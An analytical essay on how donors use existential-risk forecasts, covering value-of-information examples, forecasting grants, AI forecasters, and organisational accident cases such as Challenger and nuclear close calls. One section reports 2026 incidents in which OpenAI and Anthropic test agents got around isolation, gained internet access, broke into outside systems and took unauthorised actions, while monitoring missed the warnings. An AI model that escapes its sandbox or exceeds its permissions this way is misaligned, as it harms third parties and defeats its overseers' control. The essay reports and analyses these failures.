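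They give the example of restrictions on open AI models, which developers release for anyone to download and adapt. Restrictions would definitely hurt the companies and people who benefit from these models, in return for protection from a speculative danger. Officials would have to justify that trade, and citing the median expert's forecast of 3% would do little to convince someone who has no reason to trust the experts.

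Numerical forecasts also lose their meaning when officials interpret them. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. They think experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

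Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the danger were negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also help if the danger is high.

A strict version of the recommendation would rule out fire insurance, which is a waste of money when the risk of fire is negligible. A government may have to accept a similar limit when it restricts people's freedom, but private donors spend their own money and don't owe the public a comparable explanation. So they can pay for work that is useful only if the danger is real, such as research on controlling a superintelligent machine. But if a donor pays for a campaign to restrict AI, the government that adopts the restriction still has to justify it.

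### When a forecast changes the choice

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone obtains a piece of information first. Write *a* for the grant a donor chooses, *s* for what a forecast tells her and *U* for the amount of risk her grant removes. Then:

Value of information = E[maxₐ E(*U* | *a*, *s*)] − maxₐ E(*U* | *a*)

The first term is the average result if she hears the forecast and then picks the best grant. The second is the average result if she picks the grant that looks best now. The difference is zero if no forecast she might hear would change her choice.

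Here is a toy example, with invented numbers for what the grants achieve. A donor can afford one of two grants:

- A targeted grant removes 1% of a hazard. If the hazard's probability is *p*, the grant lowers the risk by 0.01 × *p*.
- A broad grant lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, whatever *p* is.

The two grants are equally good when *p* is 1%. If the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI is right, the targeted grant removes 0.0038 percentage points of risk and the broad grant is better. If the AI experts' median of 3% is right, the targeted grant removes 0.03 points, three times as much as the broad one. The donor's choice therefore depends on which group she believes, and she can't decide that from the XPT's accuracy scores.

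She can choose without settling that question. If she gives each group an even chance of being right, her average for *p* is 1.69%, and the targeted grant removes an expected 0.0169 points. Learning for certain which group was right would raise the expected reduction to 0.02 points, a gain of 0.0031 points.

The same is true when the disagreement is much wider. Suppose she thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The targeted grant removes 0.001 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second, an average of 0.0505, compared with 0.01 for the broad grant. If she could learn the true value first, she would choose the broad grant at 0.1% and the targeted one at 10%, raising the average to 0.055. Learning the true value would add only 0.0045 points, even though the two possible values differ by a factor of 100. If the effects of her grants grow in proportion to her spending, that knowledge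 would be worth at most about 8% of her budget.

Real forecasts are much worse than perfect knowledge. Suppose a forecaster reports "low" or "high" and is right 90% of the time, whichever value is true. After a report of "low", there is a 10% chance that *p* is 10%. The targeted grant would then remove 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0109 points on average, slightly more than the broad grant. The donor therefore chooses the targeted grant whatever the report, so the forecast is worth nothing. It becomes useful only if the forecaster is right more than about 91% of the time, and at 95% it adds only about 0.002 points.

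The answer changes completely with the donor's starting opinion. The table gives the expected reduction in risk, in percentage points:

| Her starting chance that *p* is 10%, not 0.1% | Targeted grant | Broad grant | Perfect knowledge adds | A forecaster who is right 70% of the time adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0505 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| 1 in 11 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0082 | 0.0033 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0 |

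At 1 in 11, she can't choose between the grants, and even a mediocre forecaster improves the expected result by a third. At 1 in 2 or 1 in 100, the same forecaster is useless to her. The value of a forecast therefore depends on how close the decision is as well as how accurate the forecaster is. Before paying for a forecast, a funder should work out which probability would make her switch grants.

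By this standard, the Future Fund's prizes for changing its 15% estimate look odd. The lowest threshold for a prize was 3%, but in the toy example the targeted grant is still the better choice at 3%, and only a fall below 1% would change that. A real fund has hundreds of possible grants with different break-even points, so a fall from 15% to 7% could have changed whether some of them were worth funding. Beckstead expected large sums to move, but he announced the prizes in terms of changes in probability, without saying which grants each change would affect.

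The toy example also makes *p* look more important than it is. The targeted grant's effect is *p* multiplied by the share of the hazard the grant removes, so an error in that share matters as much as an error in *p*. If the grant removed only 0.1% of the hazard, the break-even probability would be 10% instead of 1%. A donor may know even less about what a research grant achieves than about the size of the danger. If so, she should spend her money on evaluating grants. This supports Cowen's impatience with fine-tuning.

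The broad grant's fixed effect is also a convenient assumption, because better institutions might instead reduce every hazard by a similar proportion. If a broad grant removed 0.2% of the total risk, the targeted grant would be better whenever its hazard made up more than a fifth of the total. AI makes up 60% of Ord's total and 38% of the superforecasters', based on their median estimates. Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of 26, partly because Ord counts more than extinction, but the targeted grant would be better under either. A rough ranking of the dangers is enough to choose between the grants in this case, and Cowen can accept such a ranking without contradicting himself.

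Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a different misuse of expected values. If extinction is immeasurably bad because it prevents all future lives, even a tiny probability of it seems to justify almost anything to prevent it, much as Pascal argued that a tiny chance of God's existence justified belief. The choice between the targeted and broad grants avoids this problem because both reduce the risk of the same disaster, so multiplying its badness by a billion doesn't change which grant is better. The problem returns when the donor compares either grant with malaria nets.

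In the toy example, however, the decision depends almost entirely on the high estimate. A donor who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that *p* is 10% picks the broad grant. If a few alarming essays raise that chance to 1 in 10 in her mind, she switches. Cowen's warning about people who argue themselves into pessimism matters here, because a small change in how seriously she takes the worst case can redirect the whole grant.

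### What forecasting grants have bought

Charitable funders have paid for forecasting for years, so there is now some record of the results. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), ended its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The fund had supported forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments and attempts to get decision-makers to use forecasts. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through funds with other purposes, including one for AI, and its own staff still forecast how their grants will turn out, so the closure doesn't mean it has rejected forecasting.

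A public argument about the record followed in 2026. One critic had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, and had won real money elsewhere. He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no visible gains. By contrast, he said, work on other causes had freed hens from cages and saved roughly 200,000 lives with malaria nets. He thought forecasting, like blockchain, was a tool without a problem to solve, and that it survived as part of the movement's culture because it was fun and felt productive, even when someone was only correcting a market's estimate from 57% to 53%.

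The critic's total is an estimate, and it mixes grants with investments. His demand for visible results is also harder for research to meet than for bed nets. Few think tanks or programmes that fund talented people could show that they had saved lives, so a donor who applied this test consistently would struggle to justify Cowen's alternative too. The critic's argument about where the money went is harder to dismiss. If forecasts were very useful, he would expect funders to pay teams to answer important questions. Instead, they mostly paid for platforms and tools, even though commercial prediction markets had raised billions of dollars on their own.

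The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied. He acknowledged his interest in the question and said that much of the evidence was confidential. Outsiders can check only some of his claims:

| Claimed effect | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The institute's work influenced AI companies' policies on how to handle more capable systems | Very little, because the details are confidential |
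| It advised senior US national security officials and informed research at US and UK government agencies | The names of some agencies, but not what they did differently |
| The XPT helped inspire a Coefficient Giving call for better AI benchmarks | The public call for proposals cites the XPT; the institute says it heard privately that the tournament played a role |
| Major reports and newspapers cite its forecasts | The citations, but not whether anyone made a better decision because of them |

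The call for benchmarks is the best public example of a forecast changing what a funder did. XPT participants expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, but thought this progress would do little to settle their disagreement about AI's impact. A funder who believed this had a good reason to pay for harder and more informative tests. That reason depended on forecasts about the next few years of AI progress, so the funder didn't need to know whether the chance of extinction was 0.38% or 3%.

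Even if the confidential claims are true, they might not count in the institute's favour. One commenter suspected that its advice had made AI companies' policies worse, because superforecasters worry too little about extinction. The chief executive replied that this work was mostly on biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree. He also said that the institute's funders had seen the private case studies and judged their value. That is better than no outside check, but funders who have already backed an organisation are not fully impartial.

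He conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on AI progress, and that the institute had not yet identified experts whom decision-makers should trust. He said forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes, and he was still unsure whether it would have enough impact. He largely agreed with another commenter, who said that little remained of his defence without the AI examples and concluded that funders should judge this work against other AI safety grants.

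The founder of two companies that run prediction markets inside organisations had a different explanation for the missing results. His companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks, and he said that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the answers, never because the forecasts were too inaccurate. Managers ignored accurate forecasts of late launches and overspent budgets because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

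He sells forecasting services, so he has an obvious reason to blame his clients. But his account fits the toy example, in which even a perfect forecast is worth nothing to a donor who will make the same grant regardless. He wants research on how leaders could commit in advance to a response to a forecast, which would force them to identify the number that would change their decision. If he is right, spending more on accuracy won't help much until organisations are willing to act on forecasts.

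### Forecasts from machines

AI systems are making forecasts much cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects them to cut the cost of a high-quality forecast by a factor of more than 100. At that price, many forecasts would be worth buying even if they improved decisions only slightly, provided they were good enough to change decisions at all.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI models with ForecastBench, which asks about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. As Epoch AI explains, some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases of economic statistics, armed conflicts and the like. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model an average Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were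 improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would catch up in late 2026.

AI systems may have matched superforecasters slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Tests of whether the systems were as accurate as superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI. These high p-values don't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with a win for the AI systems.

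Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so machines that keep improving are compared with a fixed human score. The company has a commercial interest here, but the criticism is fair, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters still led clearly on questions from prediction markets before the July announcement, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight.

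AI systems also get help from human forecasters, because on market questions they can see the current market price. Good Judgment suspects that some entrants copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared each entrant with the price it had received. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026, and of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price. None did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Without that correction, about 25 of every 500 forecasters who were exactly as good as the price would seem to beat it by luck at the usual 5% threshold.

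Other tests give similar results. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four leading AI models on all 104 matches, and none got a better Brier score than the betting market. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals beat the bots in Metaculus's contests by a wider margin in the second quarter of 2025 than in the third quarter of 2024. By summer 2026 a team of the ten best bots had roughly tied with the professionals, though individual bots were still behind. The superforecasters in the LEAP survey seem to have been too cautious about AI's progress in forecasting as well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that their median forecast in February 2026 was that AI would beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028.

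Donors can therefore expect to get good forecasts on ordinary short-run questions very cheaply, so philanthropists have less reason to subsidise them. But existential risk has no good market price for a machine to copy, because traders have little reason to bet on events in 2100, let alone on extinction.

The institute's chief executive finds that conditional forecasts often help decision-makers most, such as forecasts of how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the toy example, the equivalent figure is the 1% that the targeted grant removes, which matters as much as *p*. Markets also produce poor forecasts of this kind, so conditional forecasts are probably the best use of whatever charitable money still goes to forecasting. The chief executive admits that researchers still struggle to match these forecasts to what decision-makers need.

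AI forecasts are cheap enough for a donor to buy a hundred, but the extra forecasts may add little because AI systems often give the same answers. If each forecast were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would almost certainly identify the true value of *p*. In the World Cup experiment, however, the four models made the same top pick in 92% of matches. Some of that agreement is harmless, because favourites are often obvious, but models trained on much the same books and websites could easily share a mistake about extinction. A hundred forecasts would then be little better than one, and the donor who thinks 0.1% and 10% equally likely would still have no reason to change her grant.

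## Human frailty and organisational hubris as causes of catastrophe

Cowen's case for funding people and institutions depends on his claim, in a post on Marginal Revolution, that much of existential risk comes from hubris and human frailty. If he is right, a donor could reduce several risks at once by making people and organisations less prone to these failings, without predicting which disaster they would cause.

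Cowen gives no examples, and his phrase covers at least four problems with different remedies:

- **Individual error** is a slip or misjudgement by one person.
- **Organisational hubris** is an organisation's unwarranted confidence in its own competence or safety, kept up against available warnings.
- **Normalisation of deviance** happens when people break a rule or accept a fault, nothing bad follows, and the breach becomes the new norm. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.
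- **A normal accident** happens when small faults combine in a way nobody foresaw, in a system too complex to follow and too tightly connected to stop. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they would eventually happen even with competent staff.

One accident can involve several of these. *On the Brink*, a book review by the political scientist Scott Sagan in The American Scholar, describes an accident at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A 21-year-old repairman dropped a socket from his wrench. It fell about 70 feet and pierced a Titan II missile, and fuel sprayed out. The missile later exploded, killing a mechanic, David Livingston. Its nine-megaton warhead landed 200 yards from the silo without detonating.

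Dropping the socket was an individual error, but people often drop tools, and the more serious problem was that a dropped tool could lead to an explosion that threw a hydrogen bomb into a field. The Air Force nevertheless blamed Livingston, claiming that nobody had ordered him to switch on the fan that set off the explosion. His surviving colleague disputed that claim. The secretary of the Air Force showed clear organisational hubris when he told reporters that he believed the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate".

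### The space shuttle

NASA's space shuttle is an unusually good case for studying these failures, because people in the programme had estimated the danger and the shuttle flew often enough to test their estimates. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers gave the low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

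The high estimates were based on the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, since many of the failures came from new designs. With very careful inspection, engineers might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle also had two solid rocket boosters, which doubled the chance that one would fail.

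NASA officials replied that these figures came from rockets without crews. They wrote that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The engineers disagreed. For the main engines alone, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the risk at 1 in 300, and those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, at 1 in 10,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, while NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000. So "the engineers' forecast" of 1 in 100 simplifies a wide range of estimates, and it comes partly from Feynman, who concluded that the overall risk was of the order of 1%.

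The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. This is how the two forecasts compare with that record:

| | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 1.35 | 0.00135 |
| Chance of at least two losses | 39% | About 1 in 1.1 million |
| Average Brier score | 0.0146 | 0.0148 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.078 | 0.171 |

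The managers' figure was far too low, yet the Brier rule hardly distinguishes it from the engineers'. The logarithmic rule separates the two much more clearly because it heavily penalises the managers' figure for the two losses. But the record cannot show that the engineers' 1 in 100 was exactly right. With only two losses, the true average risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, and NASA changed the shuttle after each accident, which may have changed the risk.

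The Challenger accident happened on the 25th shuttle flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79%, so those successes were only very weak evidence for the managers' view. The managers were nonetheless ahead on both scoring rules until the accident.

### How the O-rings became acceptable

Challenger's boosters came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between them. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that in the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, warned that cold weather could endanger the seals. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

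Hot gas had already damaged O-rings on earlier flights, once eroding a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials said they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that this misused the term. If engineers design a bridge to carry a load without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor. The designers had not expected any erosion, and nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

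NASA relaxed its standards for the main engines in a similar way. It had started with a rule like the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to certify aircraft engines, under which a part could fly for only half as long as two sample parts had run without failing. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA set the limit for one kind of blade at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, even though inspectors had already found cracks by that point. Officials defended this partly by counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely, which none had ever done.

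Vaughan went to the National Archives expecting to find a typical case of misconduct, with what she calls "amoral, calculating managers". Instead, she found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making procedure. After each flight, engineers examined the O-rings, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan concludes in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake made by people who were following the rules.

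The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reports Feynman's harsher view that the agency had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense. In his appendix, he suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding, or sincerely believed their own figure because they barely communicated with their engineers.

If managers lied, NASA could replace them with honest ones, but if Vaughan is right, honest replacements would probably have come to accept the same risks. The loss of Columbia is some evidence for her view. Foam insulation had been falling off the fuel tank for years without causing a disaster, until a piece hit the left wing in 2003 and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry. The investigators' report echoed the findings on Challenger.

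Vaughan also describes an error shared by engineers and managers, rather than a case of foolish managers overruling wise engineers. In a passage from her book that appears in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says that the two groups together developed a view of the O-rings that let them carry on "as if nothing was wrong". The engineers who objected the night before the launch had helped to approve earlier flights, and she thinks they lacked the data to persuade NASA that this flight was different.

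Normalised deviance is also much easier to recognise after a disaster than before. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and that it flew at any time with over 3,000 waivers for problems NASA had not fully resolved. An inspector looking for accepted faults in 1985 would have found them almost everywhere. Vaughan's concept explains very well how NASA came to accept the O-rings, but the inspector could not have used it to work out which of the thousands of waivers to worry about.

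Feynman praised the NASA group that checked the shuttle's flight software for keeping its standards high. An independent team tested the programmers' work as if it were a sceptical customer, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. It had found only about six such errors. Feynman saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere in NASA, although managers were already suggesting that the agency could save money by cutting the tests. NASA therefore had both good and bad safety practices under the same political masters.

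### Can good organisations prevent accidents?

Cases like the software group encourage researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that these researchers say such organisations share: leaders put safety first, people close to a problem have the authority to act on it, several independent checks cover each danger, and staff learn from near misses. Sagan summarises the theory as a belief that well-designed organisations can compensate for known human frailties.

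Cowen's preference for good institutions depends on something like this theory being true. If Perrow is right, no institution can make certain systems safe, and the sensible response is not to build them.

Perrow's argument depends on two features of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways people did not plan and may not see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects the rest, leaving operators little time to work out what is happening. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device makes the system more complex. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a reactor in Michigan that partly melted down in 1966 after a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

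They think both theories are flawed. They find Perrow too pessimistic because the only remedy he considers is adding more safeguards, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. Engineers can also provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink.

The high-reliability researchers, on the other hand, picked easy cases, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers in peacetime. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers have time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues argue that neither system is complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so their good records don't contradict his theory. They also note that the accident rate for carrier landings is fairly high compared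 with other risky activities.

Even Perrow, who thinks accidents are inevitable in some systems, spends much of his book criticising bad management and production pressure, as Collins observes in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*. Better organisations could presumably prevent many of the accidents in these systems. The dispute is mostly about how many would remain, which matters if a single accident could kill a billion people.

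In *The limits of safety*, Sagan tested high-reliability theory on American nuclear weapons, a harder test than aircraft carriers. The theory should do well there because everyone involved wanted to avoid an accident, the military had plenty of money, and it could train and discipline its staff far more strictly than a normal employer. The safety record also looked excellent, but Sagan found many close calls in formerly classified archives.

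Several false alarms happened within days of one another during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, signalling that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. On 28 October, radar operators spotted a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape simulating a Soviet attack, and they briefly reported that a real attack was under way.

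In a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995), Sagan gives three reasons why nuclear organisations can't make themselves as safe as they would like:

1. Extra safeguards can fail together. In August 2007, airmen at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Everyone assumed that someone else had checked the missiles, which sat without their special guards for more than 24 hours.
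2. Failures spread quickly in tightly coupled systems, as when a bear in Minnesota nearly launched aircraft in Wisconsin.
3. Members of an organisation have their own interests to protect, which limits what it learns. When the Air Force blamed Livingston for the explosion at Damascus, it drew attention away from the senior officers who had managed the emergency and the engineers who had designed the missile.

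Organisations do sometimes learn quickly. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air the day after one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968.

In a passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan says that politicians had asked the military to do the impossible. It had to be able to launch nuclear weapons at any moment and also ensure that none ever went off without permission. He concludes that the problems he found "were not the product of incompetent organizations". If so, Cowen's "hubris" is a poor description of them.

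Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, though, and a defender of high-reliability theory can argue that the close calls show the system stopping accidents before they became disasters. Sagan gives more credit to individual common sense and luck. Counting close calls does little to settle this, as some invented numbers show. Suppose historians know of ten close calls in 80 years, none of which led to war. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next one leads to war is 1 in 12. With one close call every eight years, the risk of war by this route is about 1.04% a year. Now suppose they find ten more from the same period. Close calls then happen every four years, but the chance that the next one leads to war falls to 1 in 22, so the yearly risk rises only to 1.14%.

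We learn more from the details of false alarms than from their number. The one in Wisconsin is alarming because it took an official driving onto the runway to stop the pilots. It would be fairly reassuring if three separate procedures had been about to stop them anyway.

### Laboratory accidents and the size of a disaster

In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people downwind. A missing logbook entry may have caused the leak. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later gave a second-hand account in which workers removed a clogged filter and left a note about it, but a supervisor failed to record this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat, and the Russian government did not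 acknowledge the military's role until 1992.

Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the outbreak was limited to the people and animals that had breathed or eaten the spores. Influenza does spread between people, and in 1977 an H1N1 strain that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and went round the world. Flu viruses normally mutate from year to year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950. The simplest explanation is that someone had kept it in a freezer and it escaped from a laboratory or a badly prepared vaccine trial, though nobody has proved which.

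A common estimate is that the 1977 strain killed about 700,000 people. It was fairly mild, and many people over about 25 had some immunity from childhood exposure to similar viruses. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament set its threshold for a global catastrophe at the deaths of a tenth of humanity. In 1977 that was over 400 million people, roughly 600 times the strain's toll.

An accident becomes an existential catastrophe only if something dangerous escapes, people fail to contain it, and the damage is so great that humanity never recovers. Accident records provide considerable evidence about how often dangerous things escape and some about how often people contain them. They can't be used to estimate how often humanity fails to recover, because so far it always has. Better-run laboratories make an escape less likely, but how bad the worst escape could be depends mainly on which pathogens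 scientists have chosen to keep or create.

### AI companies and their agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. No one is known to have died, and the damage was tiny compared with an existential catastrophe. But the way the companies handled the tests is relevant because their future systems are among those that most worry existential-risk researchers.

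OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. It was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. During May and June, agents got around both restrictions through a service they shared, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May.

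On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI restarted the tests. The people leading the response did not know that the agents had been using the service to communicate. By 8 July, agents had regained contact with one another and access to the internet. They then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

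Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew in May.

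*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly open to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

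Anthropic did not notice the incidents for months. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, the earliest happened in April, and Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The letter adds that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal tests, and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed the tests and most of the training with new monitoring, though some high-risk tasks still awaited manual review.

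The four concepts fit these cases unevenly. OpenAI's case sounds partly like a normal accident, because agents on separate tasks affected one another through a shared service in a way its designers hadn't planned. It also resembles Sagan's close calls, because people in one part of the organisation had seen something that people in another part needed to know. It is less clearly normalised deviance, because the leaders who restarted the tests had not looked at the agents' communications and decided to tolerate them.

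Anthropic describes a problem in its own training that is closer to NASA's drift. By spring 2026, it was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. NASA had responded to a similar backlog by loosening its criteria. In April, Anthropic instead froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. The freeze was a sensible response to production pressure, but it did not address the contractor's test environment, where the first break-in happened that same month.

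In August, Anthropic disclosed another, more basic lapse in oversight. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on these chats for eleven months.

Human failings don't fully explain the break-ins. Anthropic says its models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task, and may have explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In a separate incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so better configuration would not have prevented them. In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that detecting the most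 worrying behaviour in advance remains difficult. A modest, well-run company would face the same scientific problem, although it might be slower to give such a model the chance to do harm.

### Hazards that do not come from frailty

Asteroids and supervolcanoes are no one's fault, but they are only a minor objection to Cowen, because natural hazards make up about one part in 800 of the total existential risk in Ord's table. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates for natural hazards, including disease, add up to about 0.6% of their estimate for extinction from all causes. For global catastrophes the share is about 12%, but nearly all of that comes from natural pandemics, whose death toll would depend partly on how well governments responded.

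Deliberate harm is a more serious problem for his claim. A terrorist who releases an engineered virus may be competent, and training laboratory staff to keep better logbooks would not prevent the attack. A president who orders a nuclear strike may understand exactly what will follow. Cowen could call malice a human imperfection, but if "imperfections" include malice, greed and bad luck with leaders, then nearly all human-made risk comes from imperfection by definition, and the claim no longer helps a donor decide what to fund.

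The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak involved both human frailty and organisational hubris. Someone's carelessness probably released the anthrax, but the laboratory had it because the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme in violation of a treaty it had signed. Better filters would have saved the people downwind, but ending the programme would have saved them and also protected anyone the Soviet military might later have chosen to attack.

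Competition can also make well-informed, humble people take risks that they would all prefer to avoid. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to skip a safety test, and both know the odds. Reaching the market first is worth 100 to a company, and they share this equally if they arrive together. A company that skips the test beats one that doesn't, but each skipped test adds five percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost both companies 200. The first company's expected results are:

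| | Rival runs the test | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company runs the test | 50 | −10 |
| Company skips it | 90 | 30 |

Each company does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so both skip it and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had tested. Neither has misjudged the danger, so better forecasts or humbler managers wouldn't change the outcome. The companies need an agreement that each can trust the other to keep.

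The example leaves out that real companies also care about their reputations and about not killing people. But Anthropic worries about something similar. In its August post, it distinguishes slowing down within one company from slowing down across the industry, which it says requires coordination to prevent a "race-to-the-bottom". Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that would also bind its rivals, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong. If the reasoning is right, good institutions would be useful even if nobody were hubristic, so the case for them is stronger than Cowen's remark about hubris suggests.

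### Accident records as evidence for forecasters

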